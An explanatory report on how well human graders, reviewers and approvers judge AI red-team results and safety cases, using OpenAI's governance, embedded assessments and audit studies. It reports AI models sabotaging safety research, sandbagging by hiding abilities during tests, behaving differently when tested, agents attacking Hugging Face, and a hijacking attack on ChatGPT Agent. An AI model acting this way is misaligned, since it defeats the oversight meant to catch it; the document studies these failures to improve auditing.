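# How reliable is human judgement in approving AI deployments, red-team results and safety cases?

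## Who approves an AI system, and what must they judge?

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them before release. Software runs many of the tests, but people have to decide what the results show, use them to argue whether the model is safe enough to use, check that argument, and approve or refuse the release. A mistake at any step can put a dangerous system into use or hold back a harmless one.

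Four roles matter in approving an AI system. A *grader* judges whether a single attack made the model behave harmfully. An *author* turns the test results into claims about safety. A *reviewer*, who may work inside or outside the company, checks those claims for faults. An *approver* is a person or board with the authority to allow deployment or formally recommend it. One person can hold several of these roles.

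Deployment can mean internal use as well as public release. OpenAI's self-imposed rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also apply to some agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that only the company's staff will use.

### From a test to an approval

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that is good at chemistry, and wants to sell it to the public. The company's main worry is that somebody will use the chatbot to make a chemical weapon, so it starts with red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system behave harmfully. Its testers try 400 times to get weapon instructions.

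A *red-team result* is the outcome of such attempts together with the judgement of whether they succeeded. That judgement is often hard because the chatbot may comply only in part. For example, it may list the correct materials but give the wrong temperature, and a grader has to decide whether that counts as a success. If the graders count 6 successes out of 400, the *attack success rate* is 1.5%.

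Experts can get this step wrong at first. In 2025 the US government's testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's team initially thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time.

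Red-teaming is also only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways of checking whether a model behaves as intended: fixed tests for known failures, observation during training and use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. All have limits. A model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, so the company may overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave in real use.

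The author argues from a result, such as "Graders counted 6 successes in 400 attempts", to a claim, such as "The public cannot get weapon instructions from this chatbot". The claim depends on several assumptions that the result does not establish, for instance that the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would and that the graders knew enough chemistry. The reviewer looks for the assumption that fails. The approver decides whether the company should go ahead with whatever risk is left.

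### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The imaginary company might use three claims to argue that its chatbot is safe enough to sell to the public.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People without training in chemistry cannot get usable weapon instructions from the chatbot. | Graders counted 6 successes in 400 attacks. | A chemist rereads the transcripts and finds 12 more answers that would have helped an attacker. |
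| 2. Monitoring stops people who keep trying before they learn enough to be dangerous. | In a simulation, monitors stopped 47 of 50 attackers in time. | Each simulated attacker used one account, and a real attacker could use several. |
| 3. Customers will get the same system that the company tested. | The engineers' log shows the same model and the same filter settings. | An engineer loosened the filter after the tests because it was blocking students. |

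The argument ties these together: few attacks work, monitoring stops people who repeat them, and both findings apply to customers because customers get the same system that was tested. If claim 3 is false, the evidence for the other two claims shows little about the system customers use, even though every number in it is still correct.

A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if it stands, breaks or weakens a step in the case. For example, the chemist's rereading would raise the attack success rate from 1.5% to 4.5%. The author can try to answer a defeater, perhaps by running the monitoring simulation again with attackers who use several accounts, and the reviewer must then judge whether the answer is good enough. A real doubt like the one about claim 3 arose when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the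 UK's AI Security Institute had not been able to test the final configuration of the model's safeguards properly.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. An approver can't calculate it for the chatbot by multiplying the 1.5% of attacks that beat the filter by the 6% of attackers who escaped the monitors, because the first figure is a rate per attempt and the second is a rate per attacker. Multiplying them also assumes that people who can beat the filter are no better than anyone else at avoiding the monitors, which seems unlikely. Neither figure measures how many people will try, or how much harm one success would do.

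A *risk report* is a developer's published assessment of the risks of its models. It often resembles a safety case in form, but the developer may keep the underlying safety case private.

### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

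One of the two documents the group works from is the Capabilities Report, which contains the results of automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The group uses the report to judge whether a model has reached either of two thresholds set by OpenAI. A model is High if it significantly adds to an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. If the automated results are not enough, the group can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

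The Safeguards Report is the closer of the two to a safety case. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, assesses the residual risk and notes any limitations. OpenAI's example claims for such a report include resistance to attacks and monitoring of users, much like claims 1 and 2 for the imaginary chatbot. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It may also seek an independent expert opinion, but it does not have to.

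The group's standard leaves its members a lot of discretion. They must decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI describes the threshold decision as a holistic judgement based on all the available evidence. They also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if, among other conditions, this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The approvers may therefore have to judge a competitor's system as well as their own.

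OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules, covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The later framework also commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. By listing those conditions, OpenAI names some of the defeaters in advance, which gives a reviewer something definite to check later.

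Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can take more than one round. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence, and on 1 September 2026 announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also rewriting its rules. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical thresholds in November, in an assessment of its newest models quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the newsletter thezvi.

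The people who approve systems also change. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that leadership of the Safety Advisory Group rotates, with one-year terms, to balance continuity with fresh views. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. The company denied disbanding the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A measurement of how well one group of approvers performs may therefore not apply to their successors.

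Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI notes that its use of a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report parallels Anthropic's policy.

### The outside assessors

OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has used outside testers for years to confirm or add evidence to its safety claims. These testers have mostly worked through an external interface, without seeing how the company trains or uses its models internally. When METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text.

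Pressure for deeper access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ("Embedded" means that the assessors work inside the company.)

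They have different jobs:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it says that they will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about scope.
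- Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, on the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's access. Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with the models' raw reasoning and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves each staff member who takes part. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

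Apollo has less access to OpenAI's people than to its models. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that employees help outsiders find blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

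The publication terms are better than METR's were in June, but they still leave gaps. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce can publish nothing about models that only OpenAI uses, but the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete findings. Public readers will therefore find a report with no bad news hard to interpret unless the assessor explains what it could not see or say.

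Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter with more than 100 signatories, researchers asked for editorial control and for evaluators with no other significant business with the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Pilots of six weeks or four months fall well short of continuous assessment.

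That objection is fair about independence, but assessors on limited terms can still find real faults, and three of the four have specific questions to answer. The larger gap concerns the approval itself. These first assessments examine models, tests and monitoring, and thezvi points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results are used in release decisions. Until then, the four organisations review some of the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership still makes the release decision.

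### The US government's testing centre

A government body could in principle provide a check whose scope a company cannot narrow. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, is in a weak position to do so. It is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

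As of 8 November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could change or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Either way, outsiders cannot judge assessments that the centre does not publish.

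### Three questions about any judgement

Whoever makes these judgements, there are three separate things to ask about them.

An incorrect approval is much harder to identify than an incorrect grade. A grader who passes a dangerous answer as harmless has made an error, whatever their reasons. But suppose an approver accepts a release with a 5% chance of disaster, when they should have accepted far less risk. Nineteen times out of twenty, no disaster will follow and the approval will look sound.

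*Would another competent person make the same judgement?* If two graders disagree about the same transcript, at least one is wrong, or the instructions are unclear. But agreement does not show that they are right, because two graders who know no chemistry may both overlook the 12 useful answers that the chemist found.

Approvers need to know how likely their judgements are to be wrong. If an approver is 95% certain that each of many safeguards will work, but only 70% of them do, the approver is overconfident, even though most of the judgements were correct. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can ask for more evaluation before it makes a recommendation, but overconfident members have little reason to do so.

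## How can an approver's judgement be tested?

To test an approver's judgement, you need cases for them to judge and a way to score their answers. The scoring can use measures that medicine, weather forecasting and other fields have used for decades. Suitable cases are harder to find, because hardly anybody knows for certain whether an AI system was safe to approve.

### Agreement between reviewers

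Suppose two reviewers each pass or fail the same 100 items, such as red-team transcripts or steps in a safety case.

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 88 | 5 |
| First reviewer fails | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each of them passes 93 items, and two people who pass nearly everything will usually agree even if neither has read a word. If they passed items at random at that rate, they would both pass 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of them and both fail 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, so luck alone would give 87% agreement. *Kappa* measures how far the reviewers got beyond luck, as a share of how far they could have got:

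kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

If the items were more evenly mixed, so that the reviewers both passed 45, both failed 45 and disagreed on 10, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80.

Medical statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes how it arises with rare diseases, where kappa is low even though doctors agree about almost every patient. Kappa can also fall below zero, as in one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. The two reviewers above would have a kappa of −0.05 if they both passed 90 items, disagreed on 10 and never failed the same one.

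Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare categories. For the table above, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is 0.23. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could easily be misled, so it helps to show the whole table. In this table, when either reviewer failed an item, the other also failed it only 2 times in 7, which matters a great deal if the failed items are the dangerous ones.

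### Hit rates and false alarms

A tester who knows which items are faulty can measure two things that are more informative than agreement. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The two rates should be read together, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

Suppose Ana and Ben each review 120 safety cases, 20 of which have a serious fault. Each flags 8 of the 20 faulty cases, a hit rate of 40%. Ana also flags 2 of the 100 sound cases, while Ben flags 35. Ben has poor *discrimination*, meaning he can barely tell faulty cases from sound ones. Ana discriminates well but has a lenient *threshold*, so she approves a case unless she is very suspicious of it.

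A standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives 0. Ben scores 0.13 and Ana scores 1.80. If Ana flagged sound cases as freely as Ben does, she would catch about 92% of the faults, assuming that her suspicions follow bell curves of equal width for sound and faulty cases. Her employer could therefore fix most of the problem by telling her to flag more. The same instruction to Ben would mostly produce more false alarms.

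The right threshold for refusing a system depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wrongly approving a system does harm H and wrongly refusing one does harm D, an approver should refuse whenever the probability of a serious fault is above D / (D + H). If a wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1%. The approver then has to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, which is hard for anyone to do.

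Real auditors have struggled with a much easier task. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 people on work by a single researcher. The researcher ran ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. Auditors saw one version at a time, with a full record of the work. They had 90 minutes of working time and AI assistants, and could run their own experiments. They then estimated the probability that the researcher had sabotaged the work.

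Across 104 audits, the hit and false alarm rates depended on how much suspicion counted as a flag:

| Probability of sabotage needed for a flag | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 51% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% |
| 30% | 82% | 73% |

No threshold in the table gives a useful result, so leniency was not the main problem. AUROC measures how well the auditors distinguished faulty work from sound work across all thresholds. It is the chance that the auditor was more suspicious in a randomly chosen audit of faulty work than in a randomly chosen audit of sound work, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. Because that interval includes 0.5, they may have been guessing.

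False alarms make up a larger share of flags when faults are rare. About half the work in the study was sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues calculated what would happen if only 1% were sabotaged and auditors kept the same hit and false alarm rates at the 50% threshold. Out of 10,000 projects, the auditors would flag about 55 of the 100 sabotaged ones and more than 3,400 of the sound ones. Only 1.6% of their flags would be correct, so an approver who received them would soon learn to ignore them.

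### Calibration and the Brier score

A reviewer is *calibrated* if their stated confidence matches their record. If a reviewer is 95% confident that each of 20 systems is safe, and three prove faulty, the reviewer was right about 17 of 20, or 85%, and so was overconfident by ten percentage points.

The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For each system, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the system was sound, 0 if it was faulty) and square it. Then average the results:

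Brier score = (17 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 20 = 0.1375

A lower score is better. If the reviewer had said 85% every time, the score would have been 0.1275. That improvement of 0.01 is the square of the reviewer's ten-point overconfidence, and better calibration alone could not achieve more. To do much better, the reviewer would have to give the faulty systems lower probabilities than the sound ones. A reviewer who said 95% for the 17 sound systems and 30% for the three faulty ones would score about 0.016.

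Twenty systems are too few to prove that this reviewer is overconfident, though. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who says "95%" each time would still find three or more of 20 systems to be faulty about 7.5% of the time, by chance.

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.250. The auditors in the sabotage study averaged 0.283 after 30 minutes and 0.264 after 90, so even after 90 minutes they would have scored slightly better by answering 50% each time. The instructions had told them that 50% was the right starting point.

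### Why past approvals are a weak test

An approver can be judged by what happened to the systems they approved, but serious failures are rare, so a clean record may mean very little. If 1% of approvals lead to a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in n approvals is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 approvals. Someone who signed one approval a week would need almost six years to reach that number, and the leaders of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms.

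People who monitor drug safety face the same difficulty with side effects that did not appear in a trial. They use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for groups of more than 30 patients. If none of n patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is 3/n. By the same rule, 50 approvals without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

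Both calculations assume the approvals are independent. Successive models from one company often share safeguards, tests and approvers, so 299 approvals from one company are weaker evidence than 299 unrelated ones.

An approver's record also doesn't show their hit rate, the share of dangerous systems they reject, because nobody sees what a rejected system would have done. Suppose an approver accepts 80 of 100 systems, and two of those 80 cause serious harm. If all 20 rejected systems were harmless, the approver caught none of the dangerous ones, and the hit rate is 0%. If all 20 were dangerous, the approver caught 20 of 22, and the hit rate is 91%.

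Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Bail decisions are a standard example, because when a judge holds a defendant, researchers can't see whether that defendant would have returned to court. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for the evaluation come from the same decision system that people want to improve. When there are many judges and some are stricter than others, researchers can learn something from defendants whom a lenient judge released but a strict one would have held. An AI company usually has one committee deciding on each model, so researchers can't make that comparison.

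Even when an approved system causes harm, the harm may go unnoticed. A person who gets weapon instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to report it, and investigators may never connect a later attack with the chatbot. If people noticed only half of all serious failures, an approver with a 1% failure rate would need 598 approvals, instead of 299, for a 95% chance that at least one failure was noticed.

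### Tests that don't need a disaster

Because the record is so weak, testers have to create cases with known answers or find questions whose answers will soon be known. They can do this in several ways, which measure different things.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers judge the same case | Whether the decision depends on who makes it | Whether any of them is right |
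| Reviewers look for planted faults | Hit rate, and false alarm rate if the tester includes sound cases | How they would do with faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Auditors examine a model without knowing whether it has a planted flaw | Whether they can find that flaw with the tools and time available | A dependable hit rate, unless many auditors examine many models |
| Experts answer seed questions | Accuracy and calibration in their own field | Whether skill at short questions carries over to a whole safety case |
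| Approvers forecast test results in advance | Accuracy and calibration on the company's current systems | Whether they can also foresee harm outside the tests |

Agreement between reviewers is the easiest thing to measure, because nobody needs to know the right answer. The reviewers must write down their judgements before they talk to each other, because otherwise one persuasive reviewer could sway the rest.

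An approver's judgement can be tested with *seed questions*, whose answers the tester knows or will soon know. Cooke's method, for example, uses them to decide how much weight to give each expert's opinion. Seed questions can also reveal errors that an expert's stated confidence would not. *DeepFact* (2026) asked experts to check claims from "deep research" reports, which draw on many sources. Among the claims whose truth the researchers had already established, experts working alone were right about only 60.8%, although they reported high confidence.

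Before a red team starts work, an approver could forecast its results, for example by writing down an 80% chance that fewer than 2% of attacks will succeed. Unlike the record of approvals, these forecasts can be checked within weeks, even for systems the approver later rejects. Twenty or thirty would be enough for a rough Brier score, and nobody would have to build a special test.

The sabotage study tested how well researchers could predict honest results. Before the honest versions of six experiments began, three or four researchers per experiment, including the person about to run it, predicted the answers to its main questions. On average, 39.8% of their answers were fully correct, 27.6% were partly correct and 32.6% were wrong. Ten AI models did about as well, with 34% to 47% fully correct. These were open research questions, so the answers were probably harder to predict than the results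 of a routine safety test. Still, if honest results surprise specialists this often, a reviewer can't treat a surprising result as a strong sign that something is wrong.

### Planting faults

Medical journals tested reviewers by planting errors in papers long before AI companies had safety cases to review. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial that measured how often 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, detected major and minor errors. The researchers knew which errors the papers contained, so they could also count the ones reviewers missed, which an editor cannot do with an ordinary paper.

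A tester could take a real safety case and change one step so that the argument no longer works. For the imaginary chatbot, the tester might alter the engineers' log so that the filter settings no longer match those used in the red-team tests. A second expert should confirm that the change breaks the argument. Reviewers would then receive a mix of altered and unaltered cases and, for each, write down any flaw they find, where it is, and how likely they think it is that the case fails.

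A reviewer can flag a faulty case for the wrong reason, so a test should also ask where the fault is. Shenoy and colleagues scored flagging sabotaged work and identifying the flaw separately. The 12 sabotaged versions contained 33 planted flaws, and auditors had 155 chances between them to find one. They fully identified the flaw 27 times (17%), even though they flagged more than half of the sabotaged work when the threshold was a 50% probability of sabotage. Conversely, one auditor correctly described a major flaw but put the overall probability of sabotage below 50%.

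One weakness of the method is that the "sound" cases may contain faults of their own. In the sabotage study, the honest experiments counted as sound, although the researchers acknowledged that honest work can contain bugs and doubtful interpretations. An auditor who mistook a genuine error in one of them for sabotage would have been marked as raising a false alarm. That is fair if the task is to detect sabotage, but it would be unfair to a safety-case reviewer, whose job is to find any fault that matters, whether or not someone planted it.

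Results also depend heavily on which faults the tester chooses. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor tried to identify biases that researchers had trained into 163 models. It identified racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. A tester who planted only racial biases would have rated the auditor much higher than one who planted only age biases. A hit rate therefore means little unless the tester explains where the faults came from. Copying faults from real incidents would be a sensible way to choose them.

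People who know they are being tested may search harder than usual. Participants in the sabotage study also expected to find something half the time, whereas a reviewer who has approved the last 30 safety cases probably expects to approve the next one. Planting faults in routine work would give a more realistic result, as long as someone removes them before the real decision.

An approver needs a slightly different test from a reviewer because approvers mostly read summaries. If the fault is in a transcript they never see, the test measures the people who wrote the summary. A test of the approver needs a fault that is visible in the documents they receive.

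### A blind audit from start to finish

In a blind audit, the auditors examine a working model without knowing whether anyone has planted a flaw in it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, asking blinded teams to find a model's hidden objective. Anthropic has since used the format to check its pre-release audit of its own models, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*.

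Anthropic's researchers prepared five versions of one of the company's models. They trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left the other two without that training. The saboteurs were "overt", meaning nobody had trained them to hide the sabotage.

An automated agent called Petri tested the models first, using about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 conversations. One person, Sam Bowman, then had two hours to review the results and decide which models were saboteurs. He is one of the paper's authors and does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits. He could read individual conversations as well as Petri's scores and summary reports.

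He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two, so his Brier score was at worst about 0.10.

Petri's overall scores and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs, so an approver who read nothing else would have missed the other two. Petri had collected clear evidence against both, and had nearly always scored the individual conversations correctly. But that evidence was lost in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained more general odd behaviour. Bowman, the auditor, found the evidence and recognised what it meant by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

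This result is encouraging, but it covers one auditor and five models. If Bowman's true hit rate were only 37%, he would still catch all three saboteurs about one time in 20. The researchers also say sabotage would be much harder to spot in a model whose bad work looked like honest mistakes, or one that behaved well whenever it detected a test.

In a harder audit, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two models that hid abilities and wrongly flagged all three that did not. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

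Bowman is not necessarily a better auditor than this team, because the people who made the second set of models were trying to fool the auditors and had given even the harmless models strange habits to attract suspicion. Taylor and colleagues say that a detection rate can't be estimated from one team and so few models.

To separate the effect of auditors from that of their tools, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) changed the tools and used the same AI agent throughout in place of a human auditor. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had the agent investigate each one 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised that to 58.0%, and one tool lowered it to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence when the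 researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't pick out the useful parts or failed to draw the right conclusion. People could have the same trouble, but this experiment can't show how often they do.

The sabotage study comes closer to the opposite arrangement, with many people using broadly similar tools. Fourteen auditors completed at least three audits, and their average Brier scores ranged from 0.184 to 0.388. Some of that spread is luck, since most people did few audits and some of the work was harder to judge. The auditors also had reports from an AI model, and a typical report identified slightly more of the planted flaws than a typical auditor did with access to the reports. In Anthropic's audit, by contrast, a person found what the AI summary had missed.

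## How far do people agree on red-team results?

Two people who read the same red-team transcript often disagree about whether the attack succeeded. They seem to agree more when the question is narrow, such as whether the model's last answer did what the attacker asked. However, their answers can then leave out some of the harm.

### Crowdworkers grade chatbot attacks

An early measurement comes from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 American crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant say harmful things. Most conversations lasted one to four exchanges. After each one, the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). The researchers considered harm too subjective to define, so they let the crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful. The crowdworkers judged that about 35%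 of nearly 39,000 attacks had succeeded.

To check whether other people would agree, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 randomly sampled attacks on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers.

| Who rated the attack | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| The attacker and three reviewers | Yes or no (3 and 4 count as yes) | 0.49 |
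| Three reviewers only | Yes or no | 0.55 |

Leaving out the attackers also raised agreement modestly on the full scale. Ganguli and colleagues call these results "poor to fair agreement".

The 0.32 slightly understates how much the graders agreed, because Fleiss's kappa normally treats ratings as unrelated labels, so a 3 and a 4 count as a disagreement just as much as a 0 and a 4 do. The yes-or-no figures don't have that problem, and they are still low. If 35% of the sampled attacks succeeded, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 80% of the time, and that when one counted an attack as a success, the other agreed only about 71% of the time.

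The most common attacks in the sample were attempts to elicit discriminatory, hateful, violent, dishonest or bullying content, and people can reasonably disagree about how bad an insult is. Whether weapon instructions would work is closer to a question of fact, so graders who know the facts might agree about it more often.

### Eight automated graders and one person

In most published research, software now does much of the grading. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 13 used human annotators, sometimes alongside software. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading software. The review covers papers from academic venues, so AI companies' internal reports may be better or worse.

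The researchers tested how much the choice of grader matters by having different graders judge the same responses. They used each of two kinds of attack to send 520 harmful requests to each of two small Meta models, Llama-2 (2023) and Llama-3 (2024). Eight automated graders each judged all 2,080 responses. The paper's first author also labelled the 1,040 responses from one of the attacks, without seeing the automated verdicts, and counted 48 successful attacks.

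The simplest grader searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a success. Three others are classifiers, programs trained to recognise harmful content. The remaining four are "AI judges", which all use GPT-4o but with different instructions. The table shows the graders' results on the 1,040 labelled responses.

| Grader | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Labelled successes missed (of 48) | Other responses counted as successes | Kappa with the person |
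|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal-phrase search | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| AI judge, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| AI judge, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
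| AI judge, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| AI judge, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, a fourfold difference on the same kind of attack. For the other attack, the graders' estimates of the success rate range from 66% to 97%, but nobody labelled the responses to that attack by hand.

The eight graders were unanimous on 89% of the 1,040 labelled responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10, but the 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 that the person counted as successes. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the person on 92% of responses but found only 13 of the 48 successes.

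Two raters can report the same success rate and still disagree about which responses were successes. The AI judge with the 1–5 scale counted 48 successes, as many as the person did, but 16 of them were responses the person had not counted. The judge's results would have been good enough for an approver who needed only the rate, but a safety team that used the judge's list to decide what to fix would have missed a third of the successes the person found.

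The choice of grader can also change which model looks safer. HarmBench's classifier rated Llama-3 as safer, while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama-2 as safer. Only OpenAI Moderation's result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other six graders put the two models within one percentage point of each other, and the person's labels also showed little difference.

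None of this proves which grader was right, because one person made all the labels, using a rule they had written after a trial run. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, the rule counted an answer as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not fully work. For milder requests, such as fake news, the answer had to be capable of causing harm. A chemist who counted weapon instructions as a success only if they worked would have labelled some responses differently, which would have changed the kappas. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point, not as the truth. The experiment also can't show how often people agree, because only one person labelled the responses.

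### Why graders disagree

Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it as violent, while HarmBench's classifier and one of the AI judges treated it as parody. Similarly, a model joked about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that the story was false, but the phrase search counted the response as a successful attack because the model had not refused.

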